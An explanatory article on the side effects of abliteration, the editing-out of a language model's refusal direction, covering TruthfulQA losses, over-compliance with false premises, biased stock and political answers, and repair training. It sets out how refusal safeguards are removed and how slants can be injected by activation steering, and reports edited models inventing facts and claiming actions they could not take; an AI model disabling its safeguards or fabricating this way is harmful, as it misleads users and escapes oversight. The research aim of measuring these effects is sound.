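A model's capability is what it can do at its best, while its disposition is the answer it tends to give when more than one is possible. For example, a model may be able to summarise both sides of a tax dispute and still produce arguments for the same side whenever someone raises the subject. Benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K measure capability, so they can fail to detect an edit that changes only a model's disposition.

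### How answers can shift while scores hold

Suppose an edit weakens a model's preference for the true answer over a popular false one, by the same amount on every question. One way to measure this preference is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the true answer. If the edit subtracts 0.4 from the log-odds, the probabilities change as follows:

| Probability before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability after |
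|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 4.20 | 0.985 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.45 |

The edit changes the model's answer only where two answers were nearly tied. Scores would hardly change on a test of well-learned facts but would fall by many points on a test full of near-ties. The edited model's divergence from the original would also be small.

The format of a test can also hide a change. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. In the multiple-choice version, deleting the refusal direction left the probability of the correct letter essentially unchanged. When the model had to write its own answers, the same deletion made it less likely to refuse the questions it usually refused.

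### What TruthfulQA measures

TruthfulQA has 817 questions, each with a popular but false answer. One is whether juice fasts can detoxify the body. The true option is that no scientific evidence shows they can, and the false options are versions of the popular claim.

Researchers usually score the multiple-choice version in one of two ways. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model gives its highest probability to the single best answer. MC2 allows several true options and measures how much of the probability they receive:

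MC2 = probability of the true options / probability of all the options

The published score is the average over all questions. A fall of 3 pp in MC2 therefore means that, on average, 3% of the probability moved from true options to false ones, not that the model got 3% more questions wrong.

A model can guess some of the answers from the options alone. One question asks what happens if you stare at your reflection in a lake. Two of the false options involve falling into the lake and another involves drowning. If one of these were true, the others probably would be too, so none is likely to be the single right answer. The correct option, "Nothing happens", stands out from the rest. Turner and Kurzeja showed that simple rules of this kind reach about two-thirds accuracy without the questions. In response, the test's makers produced a version with one true and one false option per question.

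These flaws make any single score hard to interpret, but they affect both an original model and its edited copy. They could make the edited copy score lower than the original only if the edit changed how the model responds to the wording of the options.

### A fall that keeps recurring

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues found that all 13 models they edited to remove refusals scored lower on TruthfulQA, by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points (pp). The average loss was 3.2 pp, compared with 0.5 pp on MMLU. If the edits had no real effect and the models were independent, all 13 would score lower about once in 8,000 tries. Models from the same family are not fully independent, but these came from five families.

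Other researchers have found the same thing. Wollschläger and colleagues recorded losses of 3.0 to 8.3 pp in seven models. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) reports losses of 2.7 pp for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.2 pp for Llama-3.1-8B, although the edited Llama scored slightly higher than the original on all five of the paper's core benchmarks. *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport* (Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob, 2026) reports a fall from 43.95% to 41.78% for Llama-2-13B.

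In June 2026 an enthusiast tested an abliterated copy of Qwen3.5-27B with about 216,000 downloads. It scored 0.66 pp below the original on MMLU and 6.87 pp below it on MC2. On MC1 it fell from 40.27% to 34.52%, or 47 fewer correct answers. The copy's maker, huihui-ai, describes its method as crude, so a more careful edit might have lowered the scores less. But Wollschläger and colleagues, who chose their directions carefully, still saw losses of 7.5 pp or more in three models.

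Size does not predict the loss. Larger models lost less in every family that Arditi and colleagues tested. For example, Qwen's loss shrank from 4.6 pp at 1.8 billion parameters to 1.4 pp at 72 billion. Wollschläger and colleagues found nearly the reverse in the newer Qwen2.5 family, where the loss was 3.6 pp at 1.5 billion parameters and 7.5 pp at 14 billion.

Some of the loss is avoidable. When Wollschläger and colleagues deleted their optimised directions instead, the loss was 40% smaller on average. For Qwen2.5-14B it fell from 7.5 to 2.9 pp, but for Qwen2.5-3B it fell only from 3.0 to 2.7 pp. Arditi and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which removing a model's refusals by fine-tuning, rather than by weight editing, also lowered its TruthfulQA score.

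### Comparing internal signals with answers

A lower score could mean that the edit erased information, or that the model still has the information but now gives a different answer. A July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong tried to distinguish between these explanations. The page carries an automated rejection notice citing the site's ban on text that a language model wrote or edited. Although the notice concerns the writing rather than the experiments, it is a reason for extra caution, and the findings need replication.

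The post used a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. If an edit erased information about what is true, the probe should become less accurate. In a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe's accuracy fell only slightly after the edit, from 87.3% to 86.7%.

The model's answers changed more. On 790 questions from the two-option version of TruthfulQA, the original Qwen assigned the true option a higher probability 49.9% of the time and the edited one 46.3%, a net loss of about 28 questions. Llama-3.1-8B showed a milder form of the same pattern, while Yi-1.5-9B and Gemma-2-9B showed no significant fall. The gap between probe and answers was already 37 points in the original Qwen, and the edit widened it to 40.

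The author then had three of the models write their own answers to the same questions. A judge model marked whether each answer contained anything false, without being shown which version had written it. An answer counted as false only if a second judge model agreed.

| Model | Answers with a falsehood, original | Answers with a falsehood, edited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 27 billion parameters | 18.6% | 30.6% |
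| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31.5% | 30.8% |

Qwen's answers changed from truthful to false on 115 questions and from false to truthful on only 20, so chance is not a plausible explanation. When asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the original model answered that the tune has no recorded composer, while the edited one confidently named somebody. The author predicted before the test that Gemma would not change, which makes its result more persuasive than if the author had explained it afterwards.

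The measure counts answers with at least one falsehood, so it depends on how many claims a model makes. If each claim has a 4% chance of being false, an answer with five claims contains a falsehood 18% of the time and one with nine claims 31% of the time. Those figures are close to the rates for the two versions of Qwen, so the rise could come from the edited model making nearly twice as many claims with the same accuracy per claim. Counting falsehoods per claim would test whether longer answers explain the rise.

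The judges also agreed only moderately with human labels (a kappa of 0.61), and they came from the same model family, so they may make the same mistakes. The author edited each model only once, but Young's repeated edits showed that two runs of the same method can produce quite different refusal rates. Truthfulness may also vary between runs.

### Lost knowledge, over-compliance or a test artefact

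The flaws in TruthfulQA's options probably don't explain the whole fall. The July post used the two-option version, which has no clusters of similar answers to exploit. Answer length, word frequency and fluency together explained at most 3% of the variation between questions in how far the model's preference shifted. Flawed options also couldn't have affected the tests in which the models wrote their own answers.

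Different scoring may still explain why two tests of Gemma-2-9B disagree. The model lost 8.3 pp in the test by Wollschläger and colleagues, more than any other model they tested, but the July post found no significant change. The two tests also used separate edits, so scoring one edited copy both ways would show whether the scoring was responsible.

Lost knowledge is also a weak explanation, since MMLU scores barely changed and the probe stayed accurate. But the probe result isn't conclusive, because a probe can learn anything that separates the labelled statements, such as the sound of a familiar myth, and it can't show whether the model uses the information when it answers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) illustrates these limits in Qwen3-1.7B. A direction meant to separate right answers from wrong ones did little better than a guess based on how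 hard each question was, and moving the activations along it had no consistent effect on the answers. The refusal direction was much clearer, and researchers could use it to control how a response began.

A model can also judge that a request should be refused and still comply with it. Kabir and Tiganj asked their models whether harmful requests violated safety policies and whether a safe assistant should refuse them. The abliterated Llama gave nearly the same judgements as the original, even though it complied with such requests. In Qwen, abliteration also weakened the judgements themselves.

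Over-compliance means going along with a request, or a premise in it, that the model should have questioned. Many of the observed errors fit this description, because a truthful answer to a TruthfulQA question often has to reject what the question assumes. Arditi and colleagues give a harmless example, a question asking why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B corrected the premise. The edited model said there was no definitive proof, but then suggested reasons why governments might hide the truth. Qwen's invented composer also fits, since the question assumes that the tune has a known composer.

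Lost refusals alone could not explain the fall, because models rarely refuse these questions outright. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) counted 184 refusals from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 129 from an eight-billion-parameter one, each about 1% of a starting sample of 14,000 TruthfulQA responses. The paper's main result, that training models to sound warmer also made them less reliable and more inclined to agree with users, is a useful parallel because it shows that a change in manner can evidently affect accuracy.

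But abliterated models can still reject a false premise. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, Arditi and colleagues' edited Llama-3 70B answered that there was none and explained why the Earth is round. The July post's test for over-compliance was inconclusive because the original model already scored near the maximum. Over-compliance also does not explain why Gemma's answers stayed as truthful as before.

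Compliance with harmful requests can also be separated from a readiness to make things up. Kabir and Tiganj used reinforcement learning to make models comply with harmful requests. The models then claimed to have taken actions they couldn't take and invented facts about things that don't exist. Further training greatly reduced these false claims without restoring the refusals. If the same is true of abliterated models, further training could reduce their fabrications without bringing back refusals.

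Over-compliance is the best of the three explanations for Qwen and Llama, though the evidence for it is mostly indirect. A more direct test would compare the loss on questions that contain a false premise with the loss on equally difficult questions that don't. If over-compliance is the cause, the loss should be larger on the questions with a false premise.

### Decisions with nothing to refuse

TruthfulQA covers topics close to those that models refuse, so a change in its scores might be a side effect of answering sensitive questions more freely. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task with no sensitive content. The models read analysts' notes and a debate about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, then predicted whether its share price would rise or fall over a short period. The task covered 60 companies over 18 weeks, with five predictions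 for each company in each week.

Fafuła collected 21,600 predictions from a Gemma 4 model, a Qwen3 model and an abliterated copy of each. No model refused to make a prediction. Each original and its abliterated copy received the same material, so a rising market could not by itself create a difference between them.

| Change after editing | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise | +12.2 pp | +7.4 pp |
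| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Length of self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |

Both edited models predicted a rise more often, in falling weeks as well as rising ones. In each family the difference was positive in 16 of the 18 weeks. Fafuła specified this comparison before collecting the data. The result for words of uncertainty is weaker evidence, because Fafuła finalized the word list after the run. Fafuła could not properly test a hypothesis about very low confidence, because almost none of the models' predictions fell in that range.

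Stated confidence fell very slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen by enough for a user to notice. Fafuła argues that this rules out a general loss of inhibition, which should have made both models more confident. That is reasonable if inhibition and confidence are closely linked, but a model could become less guarded in its wording without giving higher confidence scores, and Gemma did use fewer words of uncertainty.

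A benchmark of correct answers would have missed all of this, because weekly share prices are close to unpredictable and none of the models showed any skill. The change still matters to someone who acts on the predictions. In weeks when the market rose, the edited Gemma's picks among large companies gained 0.57% on average, while the original's lost 0.04%. In falling weeks, the edited model's picks lost 0.61% and the original's gained 0.05%. A comparison made only in a rising market could therefore wrongly suggest that abliteration had made the model better at picking shares.

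The study does not show that removing refusals caused the optimism. Any change to the weights might have altered the predictions, and Fafuła did not test a control edit, such as deleting a random direction. The same maker, huihui-ai, edited both models, all the material was in Polish, and the models played a fund's research director. Fafuła acknowledges that the shift might also reflect a general positivity unrelated to finance. Asking the same models how likely a project is to finish late, where optimism means a lower estimate, would help to separate the two.

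### Political answers after the refusals are gone

People often download an uncensored copy of a Chinese model hoping to remove political censorship. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) tests whether this works, using questions about Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. It compares two original models, Bolt from the American company Nvidia and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next from China's Alibaba, with their abliterated copies.

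Ko wrote or borrowed pairs of opposing statements and measured how often each model agreed with them. One statement in a pair matches the position of the People's Republic of China (PRC). The other matches that of the Republic of China (ROC), the official name of the state that governs Taiwan. The score for a pair is

score = probability of "yes" to the ROC statement − probability of "yes" to the PRC statement

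A model that always took the ROC side would score +1, and one that always took the PRC side would score −1. Each model saw the statements in English, in the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan and in the simplified characters used in the PRC. A program converted the traditional version to the simplified one character by character, so the wording stayed the same. The averages for 16 pairs about sovereignty were:

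| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, edited | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, edited | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |

For Bolt, changing the characters had about nine times the effect of the largest change from editing. The models had no general trouble with simplified characters. They all scored at least +0.92 in every version on similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea.

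The original Qwen refused 23 of 27 requests about 1989, while the edited copy refused none. The edited copy also moved towards the ROC side on most measures, but it still agreed that Taiwan is part of the PRC, with probabilities of 0.77 in traditional characters, 0.98 in simplified characters and 0.80 in English. It also used the PRC's official names for the events of 1989 as if they were its own. Some of the improvement might not come from the edit, because the edited file stores 89 of its components at higher precision than the original does.

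Bolt had refused only once in 243 answers, so there were few refusals for the edit to remove, but the edited copy said "yes" more often to both sides. In traditional characters, its probability of agreeing that Taiwan is a country rose from 0.22 to 0.51, and its probability of agreeing that Taiwan is part of the PRC rose from 0.42 to 0.60. Someone who asked only one of these questions would see a clear political shift, in a direction that depended on the question. Ko made this mistake in a pilot test, taking a single answer that changed to "yes" as a sign that the edit had exposed a hidden bias towards the PRC. Subtracting one probability from the other removes most of the effect.

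### Whether an "uncensored" model is a neutral one

Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily make it neutral, because refusals may not be the developer's only influence on its answers. A model can also learn a political position from its original training text or from later training, and the edit doesn't replace that training. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web pages, Ko found that pages about Taiwan in simplified characters used the PRC's political terms 3.7 times as often as those in traditional characters. Neither model necessarily trained on that sample, but the difference suggests how a model might associate simplified or traditional characters with a political position.

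The edited Qwen is less biased than the original on Ko's measure, and people who want answers about 1989 are better off with it than with a refusal. But the result may not hold for other models. In the study of helpful-only models, the abliterated Qwen3.5-35B-A3B favoured the Chinese Communist Party more often than its original did. About 92% of the answers the original gave already favoured the party, so removing its refusals mostly added more answers that favoured it.

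Measuring neutrality also requires a standard, and Ko's is open to dispute. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature and says that the ROC side of each pair reflects Ko's own position. A score of +1 therefore means agreement with one side of a political conflict, and a score of zero could come from a model that agrees with both statements. Calling the state "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" instead of "Taiwan" in the statements, and giving the PRC its full name, raised every model's score by 0.10 to 0.33 and changed Bolt's score more than abliteration did.

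The differences between traditional and simplified characters are harder to dismiss because they don't depend on which side is right. The edited Bolt answered "No" in traditional characters and "Yes" in simplified ones when asked whether the Republic of China (Taiwan) is part of the PRC. A model whose answer changes with the script isn't neutral by any reasonable standard. The evidence is limited because Ko tested heavily compressed copies with their reasoning switched off and used only 22 pairs of statements. But two models are enough to disprove the claim that removing refusals always makes a model neutral.

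The slant is easier to change than to remove by editing. Ko gave the edited Qwen a four-sentence system prompt stating that the ROC is a sovereign state outside the PRC's jurisdiction, and the scores of all three versions rose to between +0.93 and +0.97. This measures how readily the model follows instructions, and a prompt favouring the PRC's position might work just as well. People who distribute altered models could also add their own slant. Ko moved the edited Bolt's answers slightly towards the ROC side by adding a direction to its activations, and reversing the direction moved them further towards the PRC side. A refusal test would not detect either change.

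## Repair training after refusal removal

When editing a model to remove refusals has reduced its ability, further training can restore some of what was lost. Practitioners call this "healing". Its purpose differs from that of compliance fine-tuning because the edit has already removed the refusals, but it can overwrite old skills in the same way. Claims that healing worked are usually based on three scores, for the original, edited and repaired models. A higher score for the repaired model than for the edited one shows improvement, but it doesn't establish that the training repaired the damage, because the same training might have improved an undamaged model too.

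### Preference training

The best-known repairs used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and it measures progress from where the model started:

margin = ln(P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)) − ln(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected))

P is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, and P₀ is the probability it assigned before this training. Suppose a model starts by assigning the preferred answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.04, and after some training assigns both 0.03. The margin is ln(1.5) − ln(0.75), or about 0.69. Each pair changes the weights less as its margin grows, so preferences the model has already learned have less effect on further training.

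In a repair, P₀ normally comes from the edited model, and the formula does not include the original model. DPO therefore moves the edited model towards the preferred answers in the training examples. Scores may rise if those answers use the skills that the edit damaged, but DPO does not train the model to match the original's behaviour.

### The Daredevil models

Maxime Labonne described an early and well-documented repair in *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (2024). The original, Daredevil-8B, was an eight-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3. Labonne found that the abliterated copy scored lower on every benchmark, and then trained it with DPO. The card for the repaired model, mlabonne's *NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated*, gives scores for all three versions:

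| Test | Original | Edited | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 44.13 | 43.29 | 43.73 |
| GPT4All (everyday reasoning) | 73.52 | 73.33 | 73.60 |
| TruthfulQA | 59.05 | 57.47 | 59.36 |
| Bigbench (varied puzzles) | 46.77 | 46.17 | 46.80 |
| Average | 55.87 | 55.06 | 55.87 |

The edit had lowered the average by only 0.81 points, and the training returned it exactly to where it began. According to the card, the training "successfully recovers the performance loss", but there was little to recover. TruthfulQA accounted for about half of the fall and more than half of the later gain. AGIEval regained only about half of what it had lost.

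Arithmetic did not recover. Labonne reports that the repaired model was no better than the edited one at GSM8K, and suggests that the training data needed more mathematics. The repaired model scored 71.8% on GSM8K on Hugging Face's leaderboard. *Adding Evaluation Results*, posted by the automated account leaderboard-pr-bot, lists 73.5% for the original. The difference is about 23 problems out of 1,319, roughly one standard error if the two runs are treated as separate tests, so even this exception is uncertain. The two models were within 0.6 percentage points of each other on each of the leaderboard's other five tests, so an average over all six would almost completely hide the gap in arithmetic.

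### What counts as recovery

The usual calculation divides the points regained by the points lost:

apparent recovery = (repaired − edited) / (original − edited)

Suppose the original model scores 70, the edited model 65 and the repaired model 69. The edit lowered the score by five points and repair training restored four, an apparent recovery of 80%.

Now suppose someone gives the unedited original the same training and it rises to 73. The edited model was five points behind its original before the training, and it is four points behind its equally trained original afterwards. Most of the improvement had nothing to do with the damage:

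recovery = 1 − (trained original − repaired) / (original − edited)

This gives 1 − 4/5, or 20%. The training added three points to an undamaged model and four to the damaged one, so only the one-point difference counts as repair.

Someone choosing a model to run at home may reasonably not care about this distinction, since they want the model that scores 69 rather than the one that scores 65, whatever the reason. It matters to anyone who wants to know whether the edit did lasting harm, or whether repair training would work on another model. It also matters to someone who could have trained the original model instead and is giving up four points to have the refusals removed.

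The corrected figure can also mislead if it is reported without the underlying scores. Suppose training on bad data lowers the original model's score from 70 to 64 and the edited model's from 65 to 64. Recovery is 100% because the gap has closed, but both models now score lower than the edited model did before the repair. The gap can also close because the test is too easy, since an original model that already scores 98% has almost no room to improve.

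A recovery above 100% should raise suspicion, because a healed model can pass its original by learning something the original never did well. For this reason, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) count any score above the original's as equal to it in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, their study of healing after pruning, in which engineers delete whole layers to make a model smaller. Pruning left one of their Llama models with 6% of its original score for producing correctly structured data, and one form of healing took it to 202%. The unpruned model had managed only 32% of those tasks, so the training had evidently taught the healed one a format.

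### Gains that need no damage

Preference training often raises the scores of unedited models. Five months before the Daredevil article, Labonne's *Fine-tune Mistral-7b with Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) presented DPO as a way to improve fine-tuned models in general. The resulting model beat the original on most benchmarks, according to mlabonne's *NeuralHermes 2.5*. Argilla's *CapybaraHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B* reports preference training on the same original model without removing its refusals. The model's TruthfulQA score rose from 52.99 to 57.07, a gain more than twice as large as the one that looked like repair in Daredevil.

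mlabonne's *OrpoLlama-3-8B* shows a larger rise with a related method, from 45.42 to 48.63 on the same four-test average. That comparison is less useful here, because the starting point was a base model that had yet to learn to answer questions at all.

Labonne also used the same preference data to repair an abliterated copy of Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct. QuantFactory's *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-dpomix-GGUF* reproduces the scores. The average fell from 51.34 in the original to 51.21 after abliteration, then rose to 52.26 after the training. This gain of 1.05 points followed a loss of 0.13, for an apparent recovery of about 800%.

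The two cases together allow a rough test. If the training was repairing damage, it should have helped most where the edit had done most harm:

| Test | Daredevil, edit | Daredevil, training | Llama 3, edit | Llama 3, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | −0.84 | +0.44 | −0.99 | +1.37 |
| GPT4All | −0.19 | +0.27 | −0.36 | +0.45 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.58 | +1.89 | +0.79 | +1.78 |
| Bigbench | −0.60 | +0.63 | +0.05 | +0.57 |

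On TruthfulQA and Bigbench, Daredevil had lost points and Llama 3 had not, yet the training raised both models' scores by nearly the same amount. That looks like a general benefit of the data rather than a repair. AGIEval doesn't fit either explanation well, because the two models had lost similar amounts and one gained three times as much as the other. Most of these changes are small enough to be noise, so the table gives some reason to doubt the repairs but doesn't disprove them.

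Fine-tuning can produce the same illusion in newer models. Abliterlitics compared 23 altered copies of a small Gemma model, including one that its maker had abliterated and then trained for role-play. That copy scored 5.6 pp higher than the original on HellaSwag, the test of likely continuations, but 6.8 pp lower on GSM8K. Two other copies, fine-tuned without abliteration on answers from Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, gained 4.2 and 5.1 pp on HellaSwag and also got worse at arithmetic. A model card that quoted only HellaSwag would make the role-play copy look fully repaired and even improved.

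### Repair data that resembles the test

If arithmetic fails to recover, the obvious remedy is to add mathematics problems to the repair data, as Labonne suggested. The score will probably rise, but the gain will be harder to interpret. Dhoka and colleagues took their mathematics examples from GSM8K's training problems and then tested on GSM8K. They warn that their results show recovery on those particular tests and may overstate recovery elsewhere.

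Even with such closely matched data, mathematics recovered slowly. After repair training on about a million tokens, the four pruned models had regained only 15% to 38% of their original GSM8K scores. With about four and a half times as much training, they had regained 29% to 58%. Pruning damages a model far more than abliteration does, so these percentages don't apply to abliterated models. The slow recovery could still help explain Daredevil's arithmetic results, since a short repair might restore easier skills but not arithmetic.

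Some of the fastest gains in repair training come from correcting the answer format. One of the fine-tuned Gemma copies scored 60.4% on GSM8K under strict scoring, which requires a fixed marker before the answer, and 81.0% under flexible scoring. The original model scored 87.0% under strict scoring. Teaching the copy only to write the marker could raise its strict score to about 81%, so it would appear to recover 77% of the lost points with no improvement in its arithmetic. A tester can guard against this by scoring both ways and adding a mathematics test whose format and problems don't appear in the repair data.

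### An original chosen for its score

The original model's score can also be a poor target. mlabonne's *Daredevil-8B* describes its model as a "mega-merge designed to maximize MMLU". A merge combines the weights of several models, and hobbyists can make many with little compute and keep the one that scores highest on a chosen test.

Suppose a 1,000-question test includes 200 questions on which every model in a family of merges is only guessing between two options. A typical merge gets about 100 of them right. The best merge from a long search might get 120, partly because its guesses happen to be right on this test. If an edit disturbs those guesses at random, about 100 will be right afterwards. The score falls by 2 percentage points although the model has forgotten nothing, so repair training has no lost knowledge to restore.

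This doesn't seem to have happened with Daredevil's MMLU score, which was 69.2% for the original and 69.1% after the repair. The merge matters more for another claim on the card, that the repaired model performs better than Llama 3 8B Instruct. The repaired model does lead by 4.5 points on the four-test average, but the unedited merge already led by the same amount, so the lead didn't come from the edit or the repair.

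### Refusals that return with the scores

Replacing an edited model with the original restores every benchmark score, but also every refusal. A repair that only pushes the edited model back towards the original partly restores both. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) addresses this problem in ordinary fine-tuned models by scoring repairs separately on undoing damage and on keeping the improvements from fine-tuning. One method scored 91.9 for undoing damage and 0.0 for keeping improvements, while another scored 24.9 and 97.1. A repair after refusal removal should keep the model's willingness to answer, so its results need to include a refusal rate alongside benchmark scores.

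Very few examples of refusal may be enough to bring refusals back. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) took models with the refusal direction removed and trained them on a general collection of questions and answers. The paper estimates that only about one answer in a thousand was an explicit refusal, yet the training reversed much of the edit's effect. The edit survived when the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback instead. That training used only the prompts from its data, so it gave the models no written refusals to copy, although the reward model did give harmful answers low scores.

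The reinforcement learning also ran for about 420 steps, against 1,024 for the supervised training. Steps of the two methods aren't directly comparable, but a longer reinforcement learning run might have brought back more refusals. DPO falls somewhere between the two because it learns from written answers. It rewards refusing when the preferred answer in a pair is a refusal.

Project AESOP's 2026 model card, *Fable5-R2-Ablated*, gives a more confusing example. It describes an edited version of GLM-5.2 that its maker trained on 4,876 further examples. The card says that the model relearned to refuse, and gives a refusal rate of 28% on a set of harmful prompts. The maker then subtracted the refusal direction again while the model ran, which should have lowered the rate, but the card reports that it rose to 44%. The card's explanation is that the training had shifted the model's activations,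 so the old direction no longer captured refusal cleanly. That could explain why the subtraction failed to lower the rate, but not why the rate rose. The card also gives no refusal rate for the edited model before the training, so readers can't tell how much of the 28% was new.

The clearest figures on how repair data affects refusals come from pruned models. Dhoka and colleagues found that their original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless look-alikes. After pruning and repair training on a mixture that included safety examples, with answers written by the original model, it refused 59% of the harmless prompts. When the safety examples were left out, it refused 6% of the harmless prompts and 50% of the unsafe ones. The two repaired models had nearly the same average benchmark scores, so someone comparing only those scores would have missed the difference in refusals.

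### Truthfulness after repair

Careful abliteration barely lowers scores on the usual benchmarks but repeatedly lowers them on TruthfulQA, as the LessWrong post *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you* points out. Testing a repair only on MMLU and arithmetic may therefore cover abilities that hardly needed repair and miss the loss on TruthfulQA.

On TruthfulQA, the repaired Daredevil model scored slightly higher than the original. But training on preference data with careful, well-phrased answers could raise a multiple-choice score without making the model's own answers more accurate, and Argilla's result shows that the score can rise a lot without any earlier loss. Having people or a judge model check the written answers of the original and repaired versions would give better evidence.

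Project AESOP's model shows that factual knowledge can be weak even when other abilities are strong. It was the best of the project's variants at arithmetic, with 96.0% on GSM8K, and at writing code, but the worst on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, with 44%. The maker blames the low score on the combination of further training and a second removal of the refusal direction. The SimpleQA ranking is uncertain because the test used only 50 questions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 58%. Still, the arithmetic and coding results alone would have given a buyer no reason to check the model's factual knowledge.

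### Whether gentler edits have made repair rarer

Later editing methods try to do less damage. Young's 2026 study lists several, including edits that leave the average harmless activation unchanged and programs that automatically search for a good compromise. If an edit lowers a score by less than a point, a normal test could not detect any damage to repair. Choosing a different edit can also take less work than training. In Young's 2025 comparison, the Yi model that lost 18.8 pp on GSM8K with one program had no detectable loss with two others.

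The published models fit this explanation. Of the 23 copies of the small Gemma in the Abliterlitics comparison, 16 were plain edits and only three combined an edit with fine-tuning. Labonne's own practice may have changed too, since mlabonne's *Qwen3-8B-abliterated* credits a new abliteration technique and mentions no repair. In *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, the copy made with what the tester calls the most surgical edit of the twelve complied with 89.8% of harmful requests, more than any other copy.

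The decline in repair training since 2024 is an impression drawn from a few collections, because nobody seems to have compared how many edited models had it then and now. Models that weren't repaired can still be damaged. The most downloaded of the 23 Gemma copies, with almost 800,000 downloads, scored 21 percentage points below the original on GSM8K.

Models that reason at length before answering may still need repair after their refusals are removed. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested four of them on hard mathematics, science and reasoning problems after deleting the refusal direction. All but two of the scores fell, typically by 5% to 30% of their original value. A drop in that range would take a model that had solved 60% of the problems down to between 42% and 57%.

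### The comparison that would isolate repair

Separating repair from ordinary improvement takes four versions of one model. The invented scores from earlier fill the table:

| | No further training | Same further training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 73 |
| Edited | 65 | 69 |

Both trained versions need the same amount of the same data. The tester should then measure all four versions' abilities on tasks that don't closely resemble that data, their refusals on harmful and harmless prompts, and the accuracy of their written answers. The refusal results are essential because a repaired model that has gone back to refusing is closer to the top row, despite its label.

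The comparison also needs far more questions than most model cards use. At around 70% correct on 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Recovery combines four scores, so if their errors are independent, the combined standard error is twice as large, at 2.9 points. For a loss of five points, this gives the recovery a standard error of 58 percentage points, so a result of 20% would be compatible with no repair or with complete repair. With 10,000 questions, the standard error of the recovery falls to about 18 points, which is enough to tell 20% from 80%. Comparing the models question by question would reduce it further.

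Testing a healing method also requires several training runs. Dhoka and colleagues ran each of their main methods three times. Four improvements in the weakest ability looked significant when the researchers accounted only for the choice of test questions, but only one did when they also accounted for differences between runs.

Nobody appears to have published all four versions for an abliterated model. Labonne's two cases and the pruning experiments lack the trained original. Project AESOP's variants all start from the same edited model. For Daredevil, producing the trained original would have taken one more training run on data Labonne had already prepared.
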